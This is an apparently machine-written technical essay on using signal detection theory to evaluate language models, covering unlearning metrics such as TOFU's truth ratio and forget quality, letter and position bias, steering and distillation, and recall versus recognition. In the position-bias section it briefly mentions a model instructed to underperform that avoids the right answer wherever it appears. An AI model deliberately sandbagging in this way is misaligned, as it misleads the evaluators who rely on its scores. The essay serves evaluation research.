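An evaluator can calculate AUC within each question and average the results, or pool the answers to all questions first. Pooling can hide good discrimination. Suppose the right and wrong answers to one question have log-probabilities of −2 and −3, and those to another have −6 and −7. The model ranks the right answer first both times, so its within-question AUC is 1. Pooling compares each right answer with both wrong answers, which makes four comparisons. The right answer ranks higher in only three of them, because −6 is below −3, so the pooled AUC is 0.75.

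Pooling can also overstate the within-question AUC. If the right and wrong answers score −1 and −4 on one question and −3 and −2 on the other, the model gets only one of the two questions right, for a within-question AUC of 0.5. The pooled AUC is again 0.75, because the right answer scores higher in every comparison except −3 with −2.

Answers to one question tend to have similar scores because they share its wording, topic and length. This breaks the area theorem's assumption that the two pieces of evidence are independent. For normal distributions with equal spread, a correlation of ρ between the two scores reduces the standard deviation of their difference:

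forced-choice accuracy = Φ(d′/√(2(1 − ρ)))

Here d′ describes the pooled distributions. If it is 1 and the correlation is 0.9, pooled AUC is 0.76 but forced-choice accuracy is 99%.

The pooled figure suits tasks in which a model classifies statements one at a time using a single cut-off. Evaluators need the within-question figure to find out whether the model still scores the right answer to a given question above the wrong ones.

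Pooling answers across questions also weakens the protection against rescaling. Changing the temperature preserves the order of single-token answers within a question but may change their order across questions, because the softmax rescales the probabilities separately for each prompt. With longer answers, even the order within a question can change, because the softmax rescales at every token.

### TOFU's truth ratio and forget quality

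The most widely used comparison of right and wrong answer probabilities comes from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024). They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained models on all of them. Because the authors are fictional, the models could not have learned about them earlier. An unlearning method must then remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and *TOFU* compares the resulting model with one that never learned about them.

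The truth ratio for a question q compares five altered, wrong answers w₁ to w₅ with a paraphrase r of the correct answer:

R = [⅕ Σ_i P(w_i | q)^(1/|w_i|)] / P(r | q)^(1/|r|)

The bars give an answer's length in tokens, and the exponents turn each answer's probability into an average per token. For a question about one invented author's genre, the correct answer is historical fiction, and an altered answer keeps the sentence but says romance. Maini and colleagues used a paraphrase of the correct answer because training inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. A low ratio means the model favours the correct answer, and a ratio of 1 means the correct answer is as probable as the average wrong one.

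The truth ratio averages over the wrong answers, whereas a forced choice depends only on the most probable one. Suppose the correct answer has a per-token probability of 0.2, one wrong answer has 0.9 and the other four have 0.1 each. The wrong answers average 0.26, which gives a truth ratio of 1.3. *Replay What Matters* (2026) gives a formula with a geometric mean instead, which is about 0.155 here and lowers the ratio to 0.78. The model therefore appears to favour wrong answers under the first formula and the right answer under the second. In a forced choice, it would pick the wrong answer with probability 0.9.

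Forget quality compares the unlearned model's whole distribution of truth ratios with the never-learned model's. The evaluator calculates the ratio for every forget-set question with each model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds D, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which give the share of questions at or below each ratio. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high value counts as good unlearning, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, treat values above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

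A high p-value shows only that the test did not detect a difference, and smaller tests are less able to detect one. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) approximates this p-value, called forget quality, as 2·exp(−nD²), where n is the number of forget-set questions and D is the gap between the two distributions being compared. With D fixed at 0.15, forget quality is about 0.8 for 2 authors (40 questions), 0.02 for 10 authors and 0.0002 for 20. The same gap therefore passes the 0.05 threshold only on the smallest forget set.

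The test also doesn't match the ratios by question. Suppose the never-learned model has a ratio of 0.5 on the first 200 questions and 2 on the other 200, and the unlearned model has the reverse. The two distributions are identical, so forget quality is 1, the maximum, even though the models prefer opposite answers on every question.

Forget quality takes the never-learned model's ratios as its target, so it avoids the mistake of aiming for a ratio of 1. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show why this matters in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*. Their method replaces a person's name with someone else's, records what the original model predicts, and trains the new model to make those predictions about the person it should forget. One version uses a single substitute name, and another averages the predictions for several.

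When Liu and colleagues trained a model to forget 20 authors in the TOFU dataset, averaging over many names produced more truth ratios close to 1 than using a single name. The never-learned model had more extreme ratios, and the single-name version matched it better and achieved higher forget quality. The likely reason is that a model without the facts still guesses from the name, the question and common patterns in text, often with confidence. It might favour Berlin as a German historian's birthplace, for example. Averaging the guesses made under many names flattens the distribution. The averaged version did better in other tests, where it invented fewer facts and more often answered that it had no information.

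Rewarding ever lower probabilities for the forgotten answers is also a mistake. Batorski and colleagues combine several measures of forgetting with a measure of remaining ability. On TOFU with 10 authors to forget, their method scores 0.79, while a model that never saw the material scores 0.71. The higher score does not mean that the unlearned model knows less than the one that never saw the material.

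The choice of reference answer can also change the result. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to remove two TOFU authors from Llama-3.1-8B. They report forget quality as the logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is the best score. The score improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but in the examples they print, the model still reproduced the original answers word for word. When they replaced the paraphrased correct answers with the originals, the score fell to −31.05.

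A score of −5.03 still means a p-value below 0.05, so this model would have failed at the standard threshold. Reading the improved score as progress would be a mistake, because the original wording remained highly probable even though the paraphrases had become about as probable as in the never-learned model.

Truth ratio still carries useful information. In *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a framework for testing unlearning metrics, a good metric must separate models trained with the target knowledge from models trained without it. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) reports that truth ratio did this with an AUC of 0.947 on 30 models of each kind. None of the 60 models had undergone unlearning, so this test was easier than telling real removal from suppression. On 150 unlearned models, truth ratio scored 0.996 out of 1 for stability under quantisation but only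 0.234 for stability after one more pass of training on the forget set.

### Position and letter bias

A preference for one letter can also make right and wrong answers equally probable on average. Suppose a model always gives C a probability of 0.97 and the other three letters 0.01 each. If the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, right and wrong answers both have an average probability of 0.25. A model with such a preference can still have good evidence about the content of the answers.

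The effect on a two-option test is easy to calculate. Let the evidence be independent and normal with equal spread, and let the model add a fixed bonus b to whichever option comes first. Its accuracy is Φ((d′ + b)/√2) when the right answer is first and Φ((d′ − b)/√2) when it is second. With a d′ of 1 and a b of 3, these are 99.8% and 7.9%. The average, 54%, looks close to guessing, compared with 76% for an unbiased model with the same evidence. Analysing the two orders separately recovers the sensitivity:

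d′ = [z(P₁) + z(P₂)]/√2

Here P₁ and P₂ are the accuracies with the right answer first and second, and the bonus cancels in the sum.

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues measured how the position of the right answer affected scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options. Llama-30B scored 53.1% with the questions in their original order, 68.2% when every right answer was A, and 41.2% when every right answer was D. Falcon-40B-Instruct showed the opposite preference, scoring 38.3% when every right answer was A and 69.1% when every right answer was D.

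To find the cause, they ran GPT-3.5-turbo with the letters in scrambled order and with no letters at all. They measured bias as the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the four answer locations. It was 5.5 percentage points with the letters in their usual order, 5.1 with scrambled letters and 1.0 without letters, so most of this model's bias was a preference for particular letters. In some other models, a substantial position bias remained. Removing the letters usually lowered accuracy, and neither warning the model about bias nor asking it to reason step by step removed the bias.

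Rotating the options is more reliable. Over four runs, each answer appears once beside each letter, and the evaluator averages the probabilities for each answer. This cancels both letter and position preferences but requires four times as many runs. Averaging also flattens the probabilities, because if the model strongly favors one letter, every answer is highly probable in one of the four rotations. An evaluator who rotates the options should therefore look at which answer has the highest average probability, not at how evenly the probability is spread.

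A cheaper correction, called PriDe, estimates the letter preference and removes it. It assumes that the observed probability of a letter is proportional to a prior for that letter multiplied by the model's belief in the answer beside it:

P_observed(letter) ∝ P_prior(letter) × P_belief(answer)

Over the four rotations, every answer appears beside each letter once. Averaging each letter's observed log probability over the rotations therefore gives every letter the same contribution from the answers, and any remaining difference between the letters is the prior. The evaluator estimates the prior from a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and divides it out of the probabilities on the rest, without needing an answer key.

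In the example from the first section, adding 3 to C's logit raised its probability to 0.51 and left the right answer, B, with 0.32. Rotation would show that C's prior was about 20 (e³) times that of each other letter. Dividing C's 0.51 by 20 gives about 0.025, which makes B the top answer again.

Neither correction shows how the model reached its choice. Sridharan and colleagues point out that an observer who can detect a signal in only one of two locations can still do well on a forced choice by choosing the other location whenever the first seems empty. A language model could similarly reject a wrong answer that it recognises as false without knowing the right one. To address this, they include trials with no signal and let the observer report none. A test of a language model could likewise include questions with no correct option and let the model say so.

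The corrections also assume that the bias depends on an option's letter or position. Instructions to underperform can create a position preference, which rotation would expose. But if a model avoids the right answer wherever it appears, as in the case where every margin is −1, its choice depends on the content of the options, so the corrected accuracy is still zero after all four rotations.

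## Whether a criterion can be moved on its own

The distinction between sensitivity and criterion is most useful if some interventions change one and leave the other alone. Psychologists can usually move people's criterion by changing the payoffs, for example by paying more for each hit, which makes people readier to answer "yes" without making them better at detecting the signal. Researchers have to test whether anything similar works on language models. Telling a model the frequency of each class comes close to moving only the criterion, according to *Represented but misread* (2026), but some manipulations that look like criterion shifts also change sensitivity.

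### Temperature

Temperature seems a natural way to move the criterion alone, because it changes a model's output probabilities without changing the logits. Before collecting any data, Cacioli registered the prediction that raising the temperature would move c and leave AUC constant. Two instruction-tuned models and one base model each answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2, for 168,000 trials in total. The evidence variable was the average log-probability per token that the model gave its own answer.

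The criterion moved as predicted, from about −2.88 to −1.40 across the range of temperatures. But AUC also rose, by 0.071 to 0.146 across the six combinations of model and question set, which exceeded the maximum change of 0.016 that Cacioli had allowed. Accuracy fell. On one question set, the base model's accuracy dropped from 59.2% to 33.6% while its AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.86.

AUC and accuracy can move in opposite directions because this AUC measures how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, not its knowledge of the facts. Psychologists treat the two as separate abilities, and Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, measure the first with a statistic called meta-d′.

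Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right at a low temperature and gives all its answers the same log-probability, so its AUC is 0.5. At a higher temperature, random sampling replaces 20 of the right answers with improbable wrong ones. Accuracy falls to 40%, but AUC rises to 0.67 because 20 of the 60 wrong answers now have a lower log-probability than every right answer. The model's knowledge hasn't changed. In the same way, an AUC computed from log-probabilities could rise after unlearning even if the model had lost many of the facts.

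The example also shows why changing the temperature is not like changing a person's payoffs. Payoffs change how the person responds to a fixed set of items, while temperature changes which answers the model gives. Those answers are the items that the analysis sorts into signal and noise.

A true-or-false test keeps the items fixed, but temperature doesn't act as a criterion there either. Let m be the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false". If the model must give one of these two answers, random sampling at temperature T picks "true" with probability

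P("true") = 1/(1 + e^(−m/T))

Sampling at temperature T is equivalent to adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.8T to the margin m and answering "true" if the total is above 0. If m averages +2 for true statements and −2 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 2, greedy decoding gives a d′ of 2. Sampling gives about 1.5 at a temperature of 1 and about 1.05 at a temperature of 2, while c stays at 0. The written answers therefore appear to come from a less sensitive model, although the margins are unchanged.

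Human observers may have a similar problem. *Decision noise* (2008) proposes that people cannot hold a criterion perfectly steady, and uses a mathematical model to show that this unsteadiness can hide real shifts in the criterion.

Cacioli's result also depends on the choice of sensitivity measure. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AUC on the same questions rose from 0.74 at the lowest temperature to 0.81 at the highest, but d_a barely changed, from 1.43 to 1.50. Used alone, d_a would suggest that temperature mainly shifts the criterion in this model. If the evidence were normally distributed, however, a d_a of 1.43 would imply an AUC of 0.84 rather than the observed 0.74. Either the distributions are not normal, or grouping the log-probabilities into 20 bins lost part of the area under the curve.

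The same disagreement appears between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. Their d_a values at a temperature of 1 are close (1.45 and 1.39), while their criteria differ by 0.48, so Cacioli suggests that instruction tuning mainly changes the response policy. But their AUCs are 0.84 and 0.77, a gap about four times the limit set for the temperature test. A prompt asking the instruction-tuned models for caution lowered d_a by 0.11 to 0.25 and hardly moved c, so it did not shift the criterion on its own either.

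Cacioli also tested for knowledge more directly by comparing the log-probability of the correct answer with that of the model's own wrong answer. The d_a was about 0 in most conditions. This comparison favours the wrong answers, because the model produced them because it found them probable. Replacing them with randomly chosen wrong answers gave a d_a of 1.7 to 3.4, but that comparison may be too easy, since a random answer need not fit the question. Neither figure is a good estimate of how well the models know the facts.

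### Steering and distillation

Dong and colleagues provide the best evidence that a language model's criterion can move separately. Their test, FLIPACT, describes a physical state, such as a very dry room, and asks whether using a certain tool would be a wise choice. A rule calculates the evidence for "Yes". The state is a whole number v, where 0 is the goal, and the tool changes it by m steps:

ΔU = |v| − |v + m|

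ΔU is how much closer the tool brings the state to the goal, and the right answer is "Yes" when ΔU is positive. In a very dry room (v = −2), a humidifier that adds two steps of moisture has a ΔU of 2, and an industrial dehumidifier that removes three has a ΔU of −3. In a dangerously wet room (v = 3), the humidifier has a ΔU of −2 and the dehumidifier has a ΔU of 3. The right answer therefore depends on the room as well as on what the tool does.

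They then fit a curve to each model's answers:

P(Yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(ΔU − τ)))

The slope a measures sensitivity. The criterion τ is the value of ΔU at which the fitted curve reaches one half, so a positive τ means the model outputs "Yes" less often than the rule warrants.

Across 44 models, a behaved like a capability, but the criterion τ did not. Within the Qwen3 family, a rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10 despite being the same size. The curve is only a rough description, because models responded to whether a tool helped or harmed but hardly at all to how much. In 9 of the 21 models with the best-determined criteria, the rate of "Yes" answers never reached one half, so τ is an extrapolation in those models. Dong and colleagues therefore interpret only its sign and rank.

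They first tried to move the criterion by steering, which adds a fixed vector to a network's activations. They chose a vector that predicted whether the model would say "Yes" or "No", regardless of which was correct. Adding it made all five models in the main experiment more likely to call a software tool on the When2Call benchmark. Mistral-Small-24B's call rate rose from 37% to 55% and its criterion c fell from 0.39 to −0.13, while c shifted by 0.03 to 0.19 in the other four models.

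Dong and colleagues considered only steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether sensitivity stayed constant. Of the 16 models they eventually steered, 11 moved significantly towards acting, but only four of those passed every check, including a comparison with random vectors of the same size.

Their second method was distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's output probabilities. The teacher was a steered copy of the model, and the student was the same model without steering, so the student could match the teacher only by changing its weights. The table shows the results on tools and situations that were not in the training questions.

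| Model | Criterion τ | Sensitivity a | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +2.33 → −2.11 | 0.47 → 0.55 | 60% → 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.88 → +0.86 | 0.75 → 0.73 | 65% → 70% |
| Gemma-3-12b | +2.17 → +0.30 | 0.36 → 0.35 | 59% → 61% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +3.47 → +0.19 | 0.59 → 0.42 | 59% → 62% |

None of the changes in sensitivity was statistically significant, but this does not establish that sensitivity stayed the same. A separate equivalence test was inconclusive for Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. The shift in Gemma-3-12b's criterion fell just short of significance.

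AUC gives firmer support. Dong and colleagues calculated it from the log-probabilities of the answers on five other benchmarks, and it changed by no more than 0.012 for any student. On one of these, QuestBench, models judge whether a problem contains enough information to solve. Qwen3-8B's AUC fell by 0.012 on this benchmark, while its c fell by almost 2 and its d′ rose by 0.72, which alone would suggest a large gain in sensitivity. The slope of its z-ROC was 1.42, so d′ changed as the model moved along a nearly unchanged curve.

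Pairs of questions show the same thing without curve fitting. Each of 354 pairs presented the same tool twice, once in a state it would improve and once in a state it would worsen. Distillation raised Qwen3-8B's preference for "Yes" on both questions in every pair. In 69% of pairs before distillation and 68–69% afterwards, the model's preference for "Yes" was stronger on the question where "Yes" was correct.

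Training on the correct answers, by contrast, raised sensitivity (a) by about 0.5 to 1.2 and accuracy by 17 to 24 percentage points, but it also moved the criterion (τ) close to 0. So the experiments moved the criterion with little change in sensitivity, but never raised sensitivity without also moving the criterion.

Unlearning and refusal training also change a model's weights. The distillation results show that changing the weights can greatly alter how often a model gives an answer while hardly affecting its ability to separate the two classes.

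### A threshold on the evidence or a preference for "No"

The shift in τ still leaves open what kind of response bias moved. Dong and colleagues checked this with the reversed questions described earlier, in which "No" favours using the tool. If τ_d is the threshold on the evidence and b is the preference for "No", then

τ_normal = τ_d + b

τ_reversed = τ_d − b

where both criteria describe the model's readiness to use the tool. Half their sum is τ_d, and half their difference is b. The calculation assumes that the preference for "No" is equally strong in both forms.

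Qwen3-14B and GLM-4-32B look equally cautious in the normal form, with criteria of 2.62 and 2.56. Their criteria average about 1.5 and −4.3 over three reversed forms. Qwen3-14B has a τ_d of 2.0 and a b of 0.6, so it is mostly cautious about the tool. GLM-4-32B has a τ_d of −0.9 and a b of 3.4. It usually answers "No" both when asked whether using the tool is wise and when asked whether it is a mistake. Because −4.3 lies outside the range of the evidence, only its sign is reliable, but the sign is enough to tell the two models apart.

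The same check changes the interpretation of the distillation experiment. After distillation, Qwen3-8B favoured using the tool 30 percentage points more often in the normal form but 11 points less often in the reversed forms. About 9 points of the change reflected a general readiness to act, and about 20 reflected a preference for "Yes". In Gemma-3-12b the changes were +9 and −11 points, so almost all of the shift reflected a preference for "Yes". This preference accounted for most of the shift in all four students.

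To see whether anything else had moved, Dong and colleagues trained students of two models from another teacher that differed from the original model only in having a higher logit for "Yes". They compared these students with the earlier ones on two benchmarks that have no "Yes" answer. The students of the steered teachers moved further towards acting, but only by 0.025 to 0.074 in c. There is therefore good evidence that response bias can move with little change in sensitivity, but much weaker evidence that a threshold on the evidence can do so.

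### Steering a model that inspects buildings

Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, tried to shift a criterion in a more practical task. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, examined photographs of buildings after earthquakes and labelled each one green, yellow or red, where red meant unsafe. It labelled only 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings red, and none of the other 28 buildings. Zhou calculated a steering vector from the difference between the model's activations on frightening and neutral photographs, after removing pictures of disasters and damaged buildings. Adding the vector raised the number of unsafe buildings labelled red to 28, but also produced 10 false alarms.

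The criterion fell from 1.35 to −0.16, but d′ also fell, from 1.52 to 1.03. Zhou had set a tolerance of 0.10 for changes in d′, so this is not a pure criterion shift by the study's own standard. The drop in d′ is also uncertain, because the original model had no false alarms and its d′ depends on a correction for rates of 0. With a single false alarm, the original model would have had a d′ of 1.03, the same as the steered model's.

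Another comparison suggests that steering may even have improved sensitivity. An evaluator can lower the cut-off on the unsteered model's probabilities until it also labels 38 buildings red. It then finds 25 unsafe buildings and makes 13 false alarms, for a d′ of 0.53. The steered model finds 28 and makes 10 false alarms, but a difference of three buildings in one small test could easily be chance. The study therefore shows a large change in how readily the model labels buildings red, but does not establish whether its sensitivity changed.

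In the system's first stage, the model describes the damage in writing. In the second, it chooses a label based on that description, written safety rules and similar earlier cases. The paper's most useful result is that steering only the first stage produced 94.4% of the increase in detected unsafe buildings. When Zhou kept the descriptions and all other inputs fixed and steered only the second stage, the increase was 5.6% of the full effect and not statistically significant.

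The descriptions changed along with the large change in c, so the model did not start applying a laxer rule to the same descriptions. Nor did the descriptions simply exaggerate the damage, since subtracting the vector also raised the average severity described but removed every red label.

### A shift in the evidence looks like a shift in the criterion

A change in perception can change c without changing d′, so a shift in c does not necessarily mean that the decision changed. Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015), in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, point out that many researchers nevertheless treat a change in c as a change in the decision and a change in d′ as a change in perception.

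The formulas from the second section show why. Suppose an intervention adds the same amount s to the evidence from every item, true or false, and the cut-off stays at k. Then z(FA) = s − k and z(H) = d′ + s − k. Their difference is still d′, but the criterion becomes

c = (k − s) − d′/2

The cut-off k and the amount s added to all the evidence affect the answers only through k − s, so adding 1 to all the evidence has exactly the same effect as lowering the cut-off by 1. Collecting a full ROC curve doesn't distinguish the two changes, because both move the observer along the same curve.

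Witt and colleagues show this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter if they point inwards. Their simulated observers call a line "long" if it looks longer than 6 cm. The real lines are 5 or 7 cm long, and the perceived lengths vary with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm. The tails change the average perceived length by 13%, while the cut-off stays at 6 cm. The illusion affects c but not d′.

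For example, if the tails add or remove 0.78 cm (13% of 6 cm), d′ is 1.67 in both cases. With outward tails, observers call 93% of the long lines and 43% of the short ones "long", and c is −0.65. With inward tails, the rates are 57% and 7%, and c is +0.65. An analyst who saw only these answers might conclude that the tails had changed people's willingness to say "long".

The shift leaves d′ unchanged only if it is the same for both classes. If the tails instead changed each line by 13% of its own length, the gap between the averages would be 2.26 cm with outward tails and 1.74 cm with inward ones, giving d′ values of 1.88 and 1.45. A bias in perception can therefore affect c, d′ or both, depending on how it acts on each class.

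Witt and colleagues also give real examples. When two beeps accompany a single flash of light, people often report seeing two flashes. Other experiments suggest that the beeps change what people see. Yet d′ for telling one flash from two is similar with one beep (about 0.83) and with two (about 0.73), while the criterion, c, differs greatly. In another illusion, two objects that pass through each other seem to bounce apart if a sound plays when they meet. Researchers who found a change in c but not in d′ concluded that the sound affected decisions, but this does not follow from those measures.

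The objection applies to steering. Suppose a model answers "Yes" when a weighted sum of its activations, w·h, exceeds a cut-off. Steering adds λw to the activations h, which increases the sum by λ|w|² on every question. This shifts the evidence inside the network uniformly, but it affects the answers in the same way as lowering the cut-off.

Dong and colleagues compared steering with a simpler adjustment that adds a constant to the log-odds of the answer word at the output. After they tuned both methods on 50 examples from each benchmark, the output adjustment did at least as well as steering in 19 of 20 comparisons. So intervening in the middle of the network can give much the same test result as intervening at the end.

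Reversed questions solve only part of this problem. If a model came to see every tool as slightly more helpful, its answers to both forms would change just as they would if it required less evidence. The threshold τ_d is therefore defined only relative to the evidence, which may itself have shifted.

### The dispute over pain treatments

Pain researchers argued over this problem in the 1970s. Clark and Yang (1974), in *Acupunctural Analgesia?*, applied heat to volunteers' forearms with and without acupuncture. With acupuncture, the volunteers were less likely to call the heat painful, but they could tell different intensities apart just as well. Clark and Yang concluded that acupuncture did not reduce pain, and that the volunteers raised their criterion for reporting pain because they expected acupuncture to work.

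Rollman (1977), in *Signal Detection Theory Measurement of Pain*, objected that d′ in such experiments measures how well people distinguish two intensities, not how much either one hurts. Suppose a weaker heat produces sensations that average 4 and a stronger one sensations that average 6, both with a standard deviation of 1, and a person reports pain when a sensation exceeds 5. If a treatment reduces every sensation by 1, the person reports pain as often as someone who felt no relief but now reports pain only above 6. In both cases d′ stays at 2 and c rises from 0 to 1.

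A very strong painkiller could also leave d′ unchanged. If it halved every sensation, including the random variation, the averages would be 2 and 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so d′ would still be 2. But almost no stimulus would feel strong enough to report as painful. Conversely, a treatment that made the weaker heat hurt as much as the stronger one would reduce d′ to 0 while increasing pain.

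Other experiments did not give Clark and Yang's clean result. *Acupuncture compared with 33 per cent nitrous oxide for dental analgesia* (1975) tested both treatments with electrical stimulation of the teeth. Each reduced sensitivity and increased the bias against reporting strong stimuli as painful. Nitrous oxide is an established painkiller, so a higher criterion is not a reliable sign that a treatment affects only people's reports. The mixed findings on acupuncture may reflect differences in the kind of pain, the treatment or the volunteers' expectations.

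Clark and Yang's data supported the narrower conclusion that people could still distinguish the intensities. The data could not show whether the treatment had changed the sensations or the reports. Researchers would need other evidence for that, such as an experiment that changed people's expectations but not the treatment.

The objection matters less for tests of language models than for pain research, where the aim was to measure how strong a sensation was, which d′ does not do. An evaluator testing for lost capability usually wants to know whether the model can still tell right answers from wrong ones, and d′ measures this when its assumptions hold. If unlearning lowers the log-probability of every answer to a question by the same amount, the right answer remains more probable than the wrong ones, and a forced-choice test will show this.

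An unchanged d′ with a higher c is therefore evidence that the ability to discriminate survived, but not that the model applied a stricter criterion to the same information. Supporting the second claim requires an experiment inside the system, such as Zhou's test with fixed descriptions, that holds the evidence constant and changes only the later steps.

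## Choosing an answer and producing one

A forced-choice test can find knowledge that a model no longer expresses in writing. But picking the right answer from a list and producing it unaided are different tasks, which psychologists call recognition and recall, and a model may manage one without the other. Multiple-choice and true-or-false questions test recognition because the model sees the answer, while a free-recall test shows only the question.

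Recognizing an answer is usually easier than recalling it. The options can cue an answer that the question alone doesn't, and a model with partial knowledge can rule some of them out. Suppose a model can produce the answer to 20% of a set of questions, and on the rest it can eliminate two of the four options and guess between the other two. It scores 20% on free recall and, on average, 60% on multiple choice.

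Recall also involves many more competing answers, which lowers accuracy as adding options to a forced choice does. With a d′ of 2, the right answer has the most evidence 92% of the time against one wrong answer but only about 12% of the time against 999. A much lower score on free recall than on multiple choice therefore doesn't show that anything is blocking the answer.

Conversely, a model may give the right name when asked an open question but pick the wrong letter on a multiple-choice one, because it is biased toward another letter, fails to match answers to letters, or is shown a wrong option more convincing than anything it would have produced itself. Training that acts only on the option letters, as DF-MCQ does, could have this effect.

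To pass a recall test, a model has to begin a reply, continue it in readable text and state the fact in words that the grader accepts. An intervention that disrupts any of these steps lowers the recall score, even if the model still stores the fact.

### Misled eyewitnesses

Memory researchers faced a similar problem when studying eyewitness testimony. In a typical experiment, people see an event that includes a hammer, then read an account that mentions a screwdriver. When later asked to choose between a hammer and a screwdriver, they pick the hammer less often than people who read a neutral account. The obvious explanation is that the false account damaged their memory of the hammer.

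Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza objected in 1985 that the same result would appear even if the misleading account had damaged no memories. Suppose 40% of people remember the hammer and everyone else guesses. Without a misleading account, 70% choose the hammer. Now suppose that half of the misled people remember reading about a screwdriver, whether or not they remember the hammer. Those who remember only one tool choose it, those who remember neither guess, and those who remember both split evenly. Only 45% choose the hammer, although the account made nobody forget it.

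McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore had people choose between the hammer and a wrench, which had appeared in neither the event nor the account. People who remembered the screwdriver could no longer choose it, so in the example 70% of both groups would choose correctly. In six experiments, they found no significant difference between misled people and the control group.

In *The Fate of Memory*, Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985) accepted that misinformation might leave the original memory intact, but replied that the new test could be too insensitive to detect a small loss. In the example, if the account erased the hammer from the memory of half the people who would otherwise remember both tools, 65% of misled people would still choose the hammer. An experiment would need roughly 1,400 answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 65%.

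Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, replaced the forced choice with yes-or-no questions, so that people could accept or reject each item separately. Another experiment measured response times on the hammer-or-wrench version. Misled people were as accurate as the control group but slower, whether they chose the right tool or the wrong one, so the misinformation had caused some interference that the accuracy scores did not reflect.

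An evaluator can use the same design on a model that developers have trained on false replacement facts, such as that Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Vienna rather than Rantzau. A test that offers Vienna and Rantzau can't separate how strongly the model learned the new answer from how much it lost the old one. Offering Rantzau and Berlin instead removes the false answer it was trained to give. If, across many such facts, the model chooses the true answer more often than a model that never learned them, it has retained the true answers.

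### Facts that a model stores but does not recall

Language models that haven't undergone unlearning can also fail to recall facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts that a model never stored from facts it stored but can't produce. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions about each and collected more than four million responses from 13 models.

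They measure storage, which they call encoding, by the model's behaviour rather than by probing its internal activations. The model sees the original article up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and must either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They test knowledge without that context, using four questions. Two ask about the fact in the article's order, such as where Oasis played its first show. The other two reverse the order and ask which band played its first show at that club.

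The model answers each question q eight times, and its grade is the share of gradable responses that are correct:

g(q) = c_q / (c_q + i_q)

Here c_q and i_q count the correct and incorrect responses. A fact counts as encoded if the grade exceeds 0.5 on at least one of the two questions with context, and as known if the grade exceeds 0.5 on all four questions without context. The researchers also let the model think, which means generating intermediate text before it answers, and this gives five profiles.

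| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

Strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26–34% of them. Thinking reduced the failures to 11–12%. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, compared with 5–20% of those not encoded. It also made correct answers more consistent over the eight attempts, which is evidence against the idea that thinking helps only by producing more varied guesses.

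The definitions create part of the gap between encoding and knowledge. If a model had an independent 80% chance of passing every question, it would pass at least one of two 96% of the time and all four only 41% of the time. The real questions are not independent, so the effect is smaller, but it also affects other comparisons. For Gemini-3-Pro, encoding fell from 99.5% for facts on popular pages to 94.5% for facts on obscure ones, while direct recall of the encoded facts fell from 84.6% to 63.3%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store rare facts but have trouble recalling them. If questions were independent, lowering the chance of passing each one from 95% to 85% would lower the encoding rate by 2 points and the knowledge rate by 29, even with no special difficulty in recall.

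Graded strength could also explain part of the effect of thinking. Encoded facts are probably closer to the threshold for being known than facts that fail even with the context, so any improvement would move more of the encoded facts past that threshold.

The reversed questions allow a more direct comparison of recall with recognition. GPT-5 passed 82.9% of the questions in the original order and 74% of the reversed ones. When Calderon and colleagues offered four options, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the models and about as hard for the other four. They infer that models store the link in both directions but can't always recall it in reverse.

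Another explanation is that the options change the task. A reversed multiple-choice question names four bands, so the model can check each one in the direction it learned, from band to club (did Oasis first play at this club?), without a stored link from the club to the band. In that case, the forced-choice result would show that the fact is present, but not that the model holds it in a form that could answer the open question.

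None of these models had been trained to unlearn the facts, so a model's failure to recall a fact after unlearning doesn't show that unlearning caused the failure. The evaluator needs to know whether the original model could recall the answer to the same question.

### Equal multiple-choice scores, different written answers

Fan and colleagues used their twelve methods to test whether unlearning methods that perform similarly on multiple-choice questions also perform similarly in free recall. They applied each method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with biosecurity text as the forget set, and then asked WMDP questions in both forms. They graded written answers with an entailment score, the share of replies from which the reference answer follows, as judged by a second model. The prompt included two worked examples of short answers so that the model would lose fewer points for format alone.

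After NPO and RMU, multiple-choice accuracy was almost the same, at 28% and 27%. The written answers differed much more:

| Model | Entailment score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 |
| After ELM | 0.38 |
| After RMU | 0.16 |
| After NPO | 0.02 |

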